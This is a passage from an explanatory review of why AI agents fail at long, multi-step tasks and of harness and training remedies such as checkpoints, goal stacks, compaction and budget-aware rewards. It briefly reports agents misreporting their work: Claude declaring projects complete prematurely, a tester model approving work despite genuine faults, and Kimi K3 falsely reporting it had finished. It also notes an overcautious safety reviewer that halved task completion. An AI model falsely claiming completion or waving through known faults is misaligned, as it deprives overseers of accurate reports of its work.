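The ban on writing makes sense for Park's question of whether the model itself has explicit memory. But a note in a file would be fine for someone who only wants the email agent to keep its no-promises policy until Friday. Some researchers compare models with the brain's store of general knowledge rather than with habits, and they also think models need something like a hippocampus, so the case for such a record doesn't depend on the comparison with habits.

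### Rewards for short, checkable tasks

Newman guessed that GPT-5 spent five hours on the spreadsheet because it had little training in setting priorities. Dearborn also partly blamed the limits of reinforcement learning. If this explanation is right, models could learn to prioritise, but developers have mostly rewarded them for something else.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can score a mathematics answer or a piece of code within seconds, but judging whether an agent spent a week on the right things may require a person and depend on what happens months later. Training on long tasks is also slow, because an agent could attempt about a thousand ten-minute tasks in the time it takes to attempt one week-long job. And if the agent takes 5,000 actions during that week and receives a single score, it is hard to tell from that score which actions were good.

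Training on one task at a time could also teach agents to persist too long, because an agent that never has to give up one task for another has no reason to learn how to value its time. If no other task is waiting, the agent loses nothing by spending another hour on a failing approach, and it might still earn the reward. In AI Village, GPT-5 lost time this way that it could have spent on games.

If this explanation is right, the weaknesses should match the gaps in training, and models of similar design should differ according to what their developers rewarded. There are signs of both. EvoCUA-32B, trained mostly on successful attempts that never went back a step, was especially bad at returning to an earlier state. GPT-6 Astra kept to an allotted time far better than Claude Fable 5.1, even when the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses. Training is a plausible reason for that difference,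 though the developers haven't disclosed enough to rule out others.

Changing the training provides better evidence. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-32B for asking relevant questions about databases, it also asked better questions about software. Patel expects training to produce control specific to one task, and this result suggests that the control can be a little broader. But both kinds of task involve noticing gaps in technical instructions. One more demanding test would be whether practice at asking questions also made a model better at dropping a hopeless task.

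This explanation is too easy to apply afterwards. Somebody can blame any weakness on too little training, and outsiders usually can't check because developers keep their training tasks secret. Training can also compensate for a weakness that has another cause, as when people with poor memories learn to use a diary, so improvement after training doesn't prove that a lack of training was the original cause.

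### Small errors that multiply

Even rare slips are enough to spoil most long jobs, so we may not need to suppose that agents lack a specific ability. LeCun's argument from pⁿ and Ord's constant risk per minute both rest on this idea. If the email agent makes one bad promise in a thousand, it may have no particular problem with rules, and a generally better model would make fewer.

This explanation is simple, and it fits the way time horizons have grown as models have become more capable in general. It also makes exact predictions, but some of them are wrong.

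In the Stroop test, GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the colours of mismatched words fell from 91% in lists of five to 15% in lists of 40, according to PNAS Nexus. If the error rate per word had been constant, the share of correct answers would have been the same at every list length, so the compounding of small errors cannot fully explain the drop.

The errors in Checkers Jumping were also uneven, clustering on a few hard moves. Self-conditioning also makes a model's errors depend on one another. The explanation can allow for this if each error makes another more likely. But then the agent has a specific weakness, since it can't disregard its own mistakes, and that weakness has to be explained by its architecture or training.

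Random slips explain poor prioritisation less well than they explain the other weaknesses. GPT-5 persisted with the spreadsheet for five hours, though it could have abandoned it after any action. Even with only an independent 5% chance of reconsidering after each action, it would have had a 99.4% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Its persistence looks more like a steady tendency to carry on than a series of unlucky slips.

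### Mistaking what is on the screen

An agent may also have sensible goals but poor information. During the same games week, GPT-5 played Minesweeper, in which players use numbers on a grid to work out which squares hide mines. According to Second Thoughts, its moves were probably about as good as random. The summary of its reasoning suggested that it wasn't seeing the board accurately, and the AI Village team thought it probably lacked the necessary visual skills. GPT-5 also kept zooming in and out, which didn't help. Newman took the zooming as a possible sign that it partly realised it couldn't see the board.

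If an agent sees the board only as a blur, changing the zoom is a reasonable thing to try, even if the zooming and its random moves make it look distracted. The spreadsheet may be a similar case, because GPT-5 had great difficulty with the dialog box for sharing it. Tools can also be at fault. The AI Village team confirmed that, besides its misclicks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a real problem with its terminal at one point.

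Misperception explains why GPT-5 lost at Minesweeper but not why it kept playing. Newman makes this objection himself and suggests that GPT-5's reasoning may not carry over well to new situations. A person who couldn't read the board would soon choose another game. To switch, GPT-5 would have had to recognise that it was playing badly and couldn't play better. It may not have recognised that it was playing badly if it couldn't see the results of its moves properly, but the public account doesn't give enough detail to tell.

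To test this explanation, researchers can give an agent the same task with better information. Some apparent weaknesses then shrink considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, badly misjudged how long it had spent on a task when it had no timestamps, but was nearly right when it had them. Song and colleagues also raised agents' success, partly by having the environment report what each action had changed.

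Other weaknesses appear even when a task is given as text, which leaves nothing to misperceive. Many small models failed a Stroop test that gave the colours as written labels. The models in R³-Bench also received their problems as text, and several spent most of their budget on the wrong problems. Perception could therefore be the main reason an agent fails at operating a website, yet not affect how it divides its budget.

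### Telling the explanations apart

More than one explanation can apply to the same failure. GPT-5 might have spent hours on the spreadsheet because it misread the dialog box, and failed to stop because training had never rewarded stopping. Correcting either fault might have prevented the loss of the week.

For this reason, a remedy that works doesn't always reveal the cause. Moskovitz and colleagues describe patients with prefrontal damage who set out for one place and went to a more familiar one instead. Frequent reminders of the destination helped them, although the damage was to a region associated with control rather than to the hippocampus. So if reminders help the email agent, it may have forgotten the rule or given too little weight to a rule still in its context. If written reasoning helps, the cause is just as unclear, because writing gives a model more computation, a chance to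 check its answer, and a fresh copy of the instruction close to where the answer will go.

Comparing several changes is more informative, because different explanations predict that different changes will help. The table lists these predictions alongside what researchers have observed. An explanation is left out of a row if it makes no clear prediction there.

| Change | Should help if the cause is | Should help little if the cause is | Observed so far |
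|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model of the same design | Accumulated error | Architecture or a missing record | In the text Stroop test, conflict raised errors by about 9 points in the nine larger models and 37 points across all 54, but there was no reliable trend with size. Models with over 200 billion parameters were still prone to self-conditioning. |
| Reasoning before answering | Accumulated error | A missing record or misperception | Accuracy on conflicting strings of letters rose from 47.1% to 91.0% in one model and from 63.8% to 98.5% in another. Card sorting reached only 53% at best. |
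| Removing rival statements and old mistakes from the context | Architecture | A missing record or independent errors | Liu's models coped well with neutral text and badly with rival codes. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 of a running total when their earlier answers were correct. |
| A harness that keeps reliable records | A missing record | Architecture | Models repaired 80.7% of planning errors when given the last verified state, and 20.7% when given only an error message. |
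| Clearer information about the surroundings | Misperception | Architecture or training | Timestamps nearly eliminated Sol's errors about elapsed time. Replacing images with text didn't remove the Stroop effect. |
| Training on the weak skill | Training | A missing record | Qwen3-32B learned to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between databases and software. Nobody has shown that such training also improves priorities. |

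## Help from outside the model: plans, memory and checkpoints

Developers can reduce some of these weaknesses by changing the harness, without retraining the model. For example, a harness can keep an agent's notes between sessions or restore files the agent has damaged. Such changes make the whole system more capable, whether or not the improvement counts as the model's own ability.

Chen and colleagues argue that the harness, the software around a model, often limits the length of tasks an agent can complete more than the model does. Their reason is that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. But Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from their review that adding such software doesn't always make a model more reliable. The benefit depends on what the software does and what is going wrong.

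### Plans and notes in files

An agent that spends three days building an online shop will fill its context window several times, and each new session will depend on what the harness passes on. In November 2025, Anthropic described two ways Claude failed at work like this. Claude tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later, in a new session, it would see that much of the work was done and declare the project complete.

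To remedy this, Anthropic gave the first session a different job from the rest. The first session turned the request into a list of features, more than 200 of them for a copy of Anthropic's chat website, and marked each as failing. It also started a progress file and saved the project in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Each later session read the notes, checked that the application still worked, and chose one unfinished feature. It was supposed to mark the feature as passing only after testing it, then save the new version and update the notes.

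The list makes it harder for an agent to stop early, because it can see how many features still fail. But Anthropic didn't publish success rates with and without these files. In September 2025 it had published figures for a simpler setup. On an internal test of searching for information, removing old tool results from the context raised performance by 29%, and adding a tool for keeping notes brought the gain to 39%.

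Testing the application at the start of each session also gives the agent a chance to catch mistakes in its notes.

### Compaction and sub-agents

Compaction replaces old context with a summary. When the context window is nearly full, the harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far, then continues with the summary and perhaps the most recent messages. This lets an agent continue a task that would not fit in its window, but each compaction requires an extra call to the model.

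But summaries lose details, and the losses add up when the harness summarises a summary. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. A rule such as "never promise a delivery date" is especially easy to lose, because it may not come up for days. Such rules are safer in a file, or in instructions that the harness repeats word for word.

Sub-agents keep material out of the main agent's context. Suppose an agent has to search 40 documents of 5,000 tokens each. It could read all 200,000 tokens itself, or it could give ten documents to each of four sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own context window and returns a 500-token report, so the main agent reads only 2,000 tokens. It never sees the dead ends the sub-agents explored, so these can't distract it. But it can't notice anything the reports leave out, such as a contradiction between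 two documents that went to different sub-agents.

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a research system in which Claude Opus 4 directed several Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90% better on an internal test than Opus 4 working alone. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Some of the gain may have come from the extra tokens; on a separate test of web browsing, Anthropic found that the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance.

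Context-Folding, which Weiwei Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines the two ideas. An agent can open a branch for part of a job, such as finding the cause of a bug. When the agent finishes the branch, the harness folds it into a short summary and the agent continues from where it branched off. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), this keeps the active context to about a tenth of its size in an ordinary agent. Context-Folding changes the model as well as the harness, because Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to branch and what to keep.

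### Removing the model's own mistakes

Compaction saves space, but a faithful summary also preserves mistakes. *Agentic Context Management* studies conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. The model guesses the missing details and, as in self-conditioning, its guesses can influence later answers even after the user has corrected them.

The paper's method, AC3, uses a second model called the analyser. Before each reply, the analyser goes through three steps:

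1. It reads only the user's messages and writes a complete statement of what the user wants.
2. It compares the assistant's earlier replies with that statement and lists what they got right and wrong.
3. It edits the context. In the version called Reset, if the analyser has found an error, the harness replaces the conversation with the statement, the work that the analyser judged correct, and the user's latest message.

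The paper calls this "externalized executive function". The harness selects the text that goes into each model call, so the model doesn't have to ignore misleading text by itself. The harness therefore handles some of the inhibition described earlier.

In one test, GPT-5.4 mini wrote database queries in 107 conversations. It got 56.1% right when given the whole conversation, 75.7% with Reset, and 94.4% when given the full task in a single message. Reset therefore recovered about half of the accuracy lost when the task was split across messages. On 100 programming tasks, Reset raised the score from 83.0% to 92.0%.

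Ordinary summarising worked no better than leaving the database conversations alone. A model instructed to compress them faithfully scored 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in another. When it wasn't asked to look for errors, it flagged none in 340 summaries.

Hiding the assistant's replies from the analyser in the first step was also essential. On a set of difficult problems, GPT-5-mini solved 80% in mathematics and 53% in programming when the context included findings from an analyser that had no access to the replies. When the analyser had access to them, the scores fell to 40% and 11%, lower than the 60% and 16% the model scored without any analysis. Telling the analyser to rely only on what the user had said was much less effective than hiding the replies. These were single runs on about 20 problems each, but the drops are large.

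Reset removes good material along with the bad. In a test of 66 passages from the assistant's earlier replies, it kept only five, none of which were known to be useful. Reset can still work when the user's messages contain everything needed for the task, but agents usually also need the results of their tool calls, which aren't in those messages.

The paper tested this with a simulated customer-service agent that had to diagnose phone problems. Deleting all of the agent's earlier messages, including its test results, reduced success to 0% for every model. A cautious form of Reset did much better, but no better than leaving the context alone.

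| Model | Full context | Cautious Reset | Agent's messages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 57.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9% | 71.9% | 0% |

With only 19 tasks and three runs of each, the differences between the first two columns could be due to chance. But these results give no evidence that AC3 helps agents that depend on tools, and it adds two or three model calls for every turn it analyses.

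### Returning to a checkpoint

Editing the context can't repair a file the agent has overwritten. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that can restore both the context and the files. Each time the model makes a decision, the harness saves a checkpoint of the model's context and the files in its working folder. The agent can use one extra tool to list up to 80 earlier checkpoints and what it did after each, and another to return to the checkpoint it picks.

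Before returning to a checkpoint, the agent writes a note about what it tried and what to avoid. The harness then restores the files, cuts the context back to the same point, and adds the note. The agent continues from there, with the note as its only record of the earlier attempt.

To test this, the researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has five to 12 requirements that the agent must satisfy at once. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that isn't met. The agent can then try again, but the run ends after five consecutive submissions fail on the same requirement. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

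| After a failed submission, the agent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Starts again with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continues, while a second model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Can return to any checkpoint (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind did best with both models, though its lead over starting again wasn't statistically significant for GPT-5.4 mini. Its advantage over the other strategies was larger on tasks that took more steps.

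One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then catalogue files, including six deliberately damaged ones, without changing them. In each of the runs described here, it repaired the library but also ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the damaged files with valid images. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started again got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it still hadn't met every requirement after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment just before cataloguing, so it kept the repairs and recovered the files. Its note warned about the wrong mode, and the agent completed the task.

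The parts of AgentRewind depend on one another. When GPT-5.4 returned to an earlier context but its files were not restored, it completed only 43.9% of tasks, fewer than an agent that simply continued, probably because its context no longer matched the files. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%. Restoring both without the note gave 51.2%, presumably because the agent often repeated the mistake that had led it to go back.

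These results look much better than those of Bang and colleagues, whose recovery procedure hardly changed agents' overall success. One reason is that AgentRewind restores files exactly, without relying on the agent to reverse its own actions. Another is that many operations in MettleBench are hard to undo, so checkpoints can help more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a more general test with 89 tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, a difference of four tasks.

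MettleBench also alerts the agent when something is wrong, and noticing this is often the hardest part of recovery. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on this outside feedback. Without it, an agent that had overwritten the files and believed it had finished would have no reason to go back. The paper also doesn't report how many tokens or how much time AgentRewind uses.

AgentRewind's most important limit is that it restores only the working folder. It can't cancel a payment, recall an email or reverse a change to a database on another computer. Going back can then make matters worse. Suppose the agent refunding 200 customers returns to a checkpoint from before it paid customer 120. The restored context doesn't show the payment, so unless the agent mentioned it in its note, it may pay the customer again.

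### Keeping a stack of goals

Sometimes the agent's plan needs repair more than its files do. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the harness keeps the agent's goals in a stack with the original task at the bottom, and the agent works on whichever goal is on top.

When a new goal reaches the top, and again after a failure or a major change, the model answers two questions about it. Does the goal still serve the original task, and can the agent achieve it now? The harness then follows fixed rules:

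- If the goal is finished, the harness removes it, and the goal underneath becomes active. The paper calls this a pop.
- If something else has to happen first, the harness places that prerequisite on top, which is a push.
- If the goal no longer serves the task, the harness abandons it and returns to the one underneath, which is a backtrack.

After two consecutive failures on one goal, the model must also diagnose the cause. A missing prerequisite leads to a push, and a temporary fault leads to another attempt. If the model decides that it divided the task badly or reached a dead end, the harness backtracks.

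In one task, an agent running Qwen3.5-9B had to request $13 from Stacy through a simulation of the payment app Venmo. The table traces the stack, with the bottom goal listed first.

| What happened | Change to the stack | Goals on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The task began | – | Request $13 |
| The model found that it had to log in first | Push | Request $13; log in |
| Venmo accepted the login | Pop | Request $13 |
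| The agent turned to finding Stacy's account | – | Request $13; find Stacy |
| Two searches failed because of incorrect search terms, and the model blamed the way it had divided up the task | Backtrack | Request $13 |
| The agent read how to request a payment and sent the request | Pop | Empty |

The paper describes the push and the backtrack, but the pops in the table are inferred from the method's rules. The paper does not make clear how finding Stacy became a separate goal, since it counts only one push in this run.

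The agent passed all seven of the task's checks. Another agent, which instead wrote a sentence before each action comparing its situation with its goal, sent Stacy the money rather than requesting it and passed only one check. The stack kept the word "request" visible to the first agent, but that may not be why it avoided the same mistake. The diagnosis concerned the failed searches, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it detected any confusion between sending and requesting.

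They tested the method on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps; ALFWorld, which simulates household chores; and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The table shows success without and with the stack.

| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, hard | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.3% → 35.7% | 8.6% → 30.7% | 81.3% → 87.3% | 33.2% → 47.4% |
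| GPT-4o | 48.8% → 50.0% | 30.2% → 31.7% | 85.1% → 94.8% | 50.7% → 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.1% → 66.1% | 56.1% → 60.0% | 84.3% → 94.8% | 57.8% → 71.6% |

Every score rose, but some gains were tiny. GPT-4o's improvement on the normal AppWorld tasks amounts to two more tasks out of 168.

Part of the gain on AppWorld may come from a hint in the instructions. For that benchmark, they told the model to check the original task only for a missing login, and many AppWorld tasks require logging in. The agents without a stack also received instructions about logging in, but nothing made them check before they acted. Prerequisites accounted for most of the changes to the stack. On the hard AppWorld tasks, Qwen added at least one prerequisite to the stack in 93.5% of runs and backtracked in 27.3%.

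For Qwen, the extra checks doubled the tokens used per attempt on the hard AppWorld tasks, from 223,000 to 449,000, but it solved so many more tasks that the tokens used per success fell by 44%. Tokens per success rose by 71% on ScienceWorld and hardly changed on ALFWorld.

A stack can also hurt performance if the harness manages it badly. With a stack but no diagnosis after repeated failures, GPT-4o completed 39.3% of the normal AppWorld tasks, compared with 48.8% with no stack. Backtracking changes only the plan, so if the agent had already sent Stacy the money, returning to the goal of requesting it wouldn't undo the payment.

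### A planner made of modules

Taylor Webb, Shanka Subhra Mondal and Ida Momennejad published a more elaborate design in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They noted that language models can often carry out the separate parts of planning but struggle to coordinate them, so their Modular Agentic Planner uses a separate model call for each part. The roles of these calls are inspired by functions that neuroscientists associate with different brain regions.

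One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a pile of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One module breaks the puzzle into smaller goals, such as freeing the largest disc. Another proposes moves. A monitor checks them against the rules and sends back any illegal move with an explanation. A predictor works out the position each legal move would lead to, and an evaluator estimates how far that position is from the goal. A coordinating module decides when the agent has reached one goal and should start on the next.

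Like inhibition, the monitor stops a tempting but illegal move before the agent makes it. The predictor and evaluator let the system reject a bad move without having to undo it. Webb and colleagues found that the planner did better than ordinary prompting and several rival agent designs on the Tower of Hanoi, route-finding in networks, and a standard set of planning problems. It also improved the results of a smaller, cheaper model.

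However, the system makes several calls to a model for each move it considers. The main experiments used GPT-4, which answered without writing out long reasoning first. Later models that do so can propose, test and reject moves within a single answer, so they may gain less from separate modules. The design also suits puzzles better than office work, because a model can predict the result of moving a disc almost perfectly but is worse at predicting how a customer will react to an email.

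### Checkers that miss the same errors

Many of these remedies rely on a model to check a model, which works less well if both tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its steps and a checker catches 80% of them. Only 2% of steps then contain an uncaught mistake, and a second, independent check would reduce this to 0.4%. But suppose the checker can't recognise half of the mistakes, because it misunderstands the same things as the agent. If it catches 80% of the rest, 6% of steps contain an uncaught mistake, and checking again with the same model would only reduce this to 5.2%.

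The goal stack has this weakness, since the same model pursues the goals and judges whether they make sense. If it wrongly judges that a goal is finished, the harness will remove that goal. A separate call doesn't guarantee independence either. In AC3, the analyser picked up the assistant's mistakes when it read the assistant's replies.

A checker can also raise too many false alarms. In the MettleBench experiment, a model with four billion parameters reviewed every action and blocked those it considered unsafe. GPT-5.4 completed barely half as many tasks with this reviewer as without it. The reviewer wasn't designed to improve success rates, but the result shows how much a poor checker can lower them. Other checkers are too lenient. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that when it first used Claude to test applications Claude had built, the tester would find genuine faults, decide that they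 didn't matter, and approve the work.

Programs are better checkers when the requirements are exact. Albayaydh and colleagues describe results on TravelPlanner, which asks for itineraries that meet many conditions, such as a budget and a choice of hotel. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models about 10%. The best system that combined reasoning models with formal checking programs and critics reached about 65%. A program that adds up prices isn't affected by the model's misunderstandings, but it can't judge whether a family would enjoy the trip.

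Extra attempts may help little without a reliable way to check the results. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor several attempts at each task reliably improved results, partly because the agents couldn't identify which of their attempts had succeeded.

### Do stronger models need less help?

If a harness only makes up for a model's weaknesses, better models should need less of it. Anthropic's experience in building applications partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when its context window seemed nearly full, so Anthropic's harness regularly started a fresh session with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, and Anthropic dropped the restarts. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short stages.

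It kept the planning agent and the testing agent, though it found the tester was worth its cost only on work the model couldn't yet do reliably alone. In one comparison using Opus 4.5, the full harness took six hours and $200 to build a program for making video games, while the model alone took 20 minutes and $9. The cheaper version looked plausible, but its central feature, playing the game, didn't work.

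Experiments with goal stacks give mixed evidence on whether weaker models benefit more. On the hard AppWorld tasks, the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 22 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained four. But on ScienceWorld the two gained almost the same, even though DeepSeek started with a much higher score.

AgentRewind eliminated about two thirds of GPT-5.4's failures on MettleBench but only about a quarter of those of the weaker GPT-5.4 mini, probably because using a checkpoint well takes judgement. The agent has to recognise that its current approach is hopeless, choose the right moment to return to, and write a note that will prevent the same mistake.

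Whether better models will still need help may therefore depend on what the harness provides. A better model may not need a reminder to finish one feature at a time, but no model can recover a deleted file if no copy exists. A better model might make its own backup before a risky step, but it would still need somewhere to store it.

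## Changes to training and to the model itself

A harness can give an agent notes and checkpoints, but the agent still has to use them well. Developers can also try to improve the model itself by changing its training or its architecture. Researchers have built and tested many training methods, mostly on small open models. Most proposals for improving control through architecture have been argued for but not yet tested.

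### One reward for a long job

Reinforcement learning often gives an agent a single reward at the end of a task. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions to book a flight and gets them all right except the third, where it picks July instead of June. The booking is wrong, so the reward is zero, but the reward doesn't show which action was wrong. Researchers call the problem of identifying that action credit assignment.

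A common training method called GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. In a simple version, every action in a successful attempt counts as 0.75 better than average, and every action in a failed attempt as 0.25 worse. If a failed attempt contains 19 correct actions and one mistake, training therefore discourages the correct actions as much as the mistake.

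Over enough attempts this averages out, because the correct actions also appear in successful attempts and picking July doesn't. But longer tasks need more attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per programming task. If one turn ruined such a run, the other 63 would be penalised equally.

One remedy is to judge each step of the model's work. Chen and colleagues describe a mathematics experiment in which a reward model trained on every step of a solution did significantly better than one trained only on final answers. But people had to provide 800,000 labels, and collecting that many for each new kind of agent task would be far too expensive.

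A remedy that needs fewer resources, used by a method called GiGPO, is to compare attempts that reach the same point. If several attempts arrive at the calendar page, and those that pick June do better than those that pick July, training can credit that choice. The comparison can mislead, since an attempt that picked June may fail later for another reason. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the comparison less weight when the results vary mainly because of what happened afterwards. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the individual step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was. Both papers report better average results than rival methods on simulated household chores and online shopping.

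It is less clear that finer credit helps in general. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with several methods on four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling into holes, programming, using tools and querying databases. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B solved a task at least once in eight attempts, with either the full number of turns or a quarter of them.

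| Task | Turns allowed | Before this training | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | All | 58.5% | 78.0% | 71.5% |
| Programming | All | 56.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Tools | All | 37.8% | 45.0% | 43.5% |
| Databases | All | 40.8% | 49.4% | 45.6% |
| Grid | A quarter | 34.0% | 31.9% | 34.6% |
| Programming | A quarter | 42.8% | 31.5% | 28.7% |
| Tools | A quarter | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Databases | A quarter | 29.8% | 27.0% | 22.8% |

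When the model had all its turns, both methods improved it, but GiGPO did worse than GRPO on every task. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GiGPO did better than GRPO on two tasks and worse on two. Its clearest advantage was on the grid with few turns, where it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 28.7% to 38.4%.

### Better repairs, but not better steps

With only a quarter of the turns, the model trained with GRPO did worse on all four tasks than it had before training. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared single actions by the trained and untrained Qwen3-4B in the grid and programming tasks, where a program can score each action. They put both models in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 42.8% of situations on the grid and 46.8% in programming.

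The result reversed when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand. The trained model then acted better in 65.7% of situations on the grid and 67.3% in programming. It was also more likely to complete the task from there (51.3% against 38.6% on the grid, and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming).

A single reward at the end could help explain this, because an agent gets the same reward whether it recovers from a mistake or never makes one. That does little harm if the agent has plenty of turns and can undo what it did, but it does more harm if the agent sends refunds, because a mistaken payment may be impossible to correct. The experiment also gives some support to METR's view that agents have improved partly by adapting to their mistakes, though the evidence comes only from small models.

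### Practising repair

Developers can also train a model on examples of recovery. Most examples of agents at work come from successful runs, which contain few errors to repair. *PALADIN* (2025) created more than 50,000 recovery examples by inserting tool failures into existing runs and having GPT-5 write the recoveries. *ReTerm* (2026) starts from real failures in terminal tasks. When the student model fails, a teacher model takes over. The student then trains only on the teacher's part, so that it learns the repair without learning to imitate the mistake.

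Real failures differ from invented ones. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents on long computer tasks. Planning or perception errors caused 57.3% of the failures, and execution errors, such as a wrong click, caused 19.1%. They estimate that execution errors made up 84% and 71% of two earlier datasets.

The real errors also stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. In one run, a user asked for his usual salad order, and the model Kimi K3 failed to open his order history at step 3. The error became clear only at step 43, when the model falsely reported that it had finished.

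Hu and colleagues cut off failed runs at various points after the error and had an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, try to complete the task from there, with hints about what had gone wrong. When it couldn't, a teacher model tried instead. They kept the continuations that passed an automatic check, removed the hints, and trained Qwen on these 8,577 examples. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks.

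| Measure | Before training | Trained on successful runs | Trained on recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed an earlier error | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Completed a task from a clean start, in at least one of three attempts | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |

Practice at recovery therefore helped much more than extra practice at the same tasks. The success rate also rose from 24.1% to 34.9% on Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites outside the training environment. Some of that gain could have come from more practice at using a computer rather than from practice at recovery.

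However, agents that noticed an error seldom repaired it fully. When the trained model took over immediately after one of the original model's errors, it completed 4.7% of the tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original. Neither model completed any tasks when starting 20 or more steps after the error. Across all six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error, compared with 12.2% when it didn't. Larger improvements will probably require training agents to trace an error's consequences as well as spot it.

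A fixed set of examples also goes out of date, because a model makes different mistakes as it improves. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) addresses this during reinforcement learning. Whenever the model makes an error with a tool, a second model writes a diagnosis, and the first model practises several ways to continue. On a test of tool use over several turns, this raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

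### Learning to keep to a budget

An agent that knows its budget may still overspend. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict, as they worked, how much more of their budget a task would take, and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were not necessarily better at this. The correlation was about 0.35, though five agents are too few to measure it precisely.

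Zhu and colleagues tried to train this ability with a method called BudgetMix. It randomly varies the number of turns allowed, tells the agent how many remain, and gives no reward if the agent runs out before finishing. With a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-8B scored 6 to 14 points higher on the four tasks than with ordinary GRPO, and it improved on its pre-training-run score on all four. With all its turns, it gained about two points at most. The gains were measured on the kinds of task used in training, so they don't show whether the agent would budget well on other kinds.

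Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared eleven ways of rewarding agents. Most of their experiments used AppWorld's simulated apps, with a limit on steps, tokens or calls to the apps. Two of the simplest rewards show how a small change can affect when an agent should give up:

- Gate gives 1 point for finishing the task within budget and nothing otherwise.
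- Gate-Neg is the same, except that going over budget costs a point.

Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of finishing within budget and will otherwise overspend. Under Gate, carrying on is worth 0.25 points on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the agent should carry on. Under Gate-Neg, carrying on is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average, so the agent should stop.

The results fit this reasoning. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets most reliably, but their success rate was on average 6.0 points below that of the best method for each budget. The average gap was 3.3 points for Gate and smallest, at 2.9 points, for Dual, a reward that penalises both how often an agent exceeds its budget and by how much.

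Agents trained with Gate, Dual and a similar reward also combined more calls when they had fewer steps, making about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. An agent rewarded only for success made about one call per step whatever its budget, although it received the same advice to combine calls.

The better methods kept their advantage with budgets the agents hadn't trained on, with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. This is good evidence that the skill carries over, although agents on ASTRA act by writing Python code, as they did in training. Each run contained only one task, so the agents learned to divide a budget among its steps without having to judge whether another task deserved it more.

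Lamb and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K3, a large model, used budget rewards to train a separate version for each of several effort levels, then combined the versions into one model.

However, a limit on tokens doesn't limit how long a task takes, since a command of only a few tokens can start a ten-hour training run. *Timely Machine* (2026) makes this distinction and argues that a model should learn to take account of time, including time spent waiting for tools.

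### Training a model to write its own summaries

A model that summarises its own context may never have been trained on whether its summaries help it complete the task. *CompactionRL* (2026) rewards both the summaries and the actions according to whether the task succeeds. If a summary omits the rule about delivery dates and the agent later breaks that rule, training can discourage such summaries.

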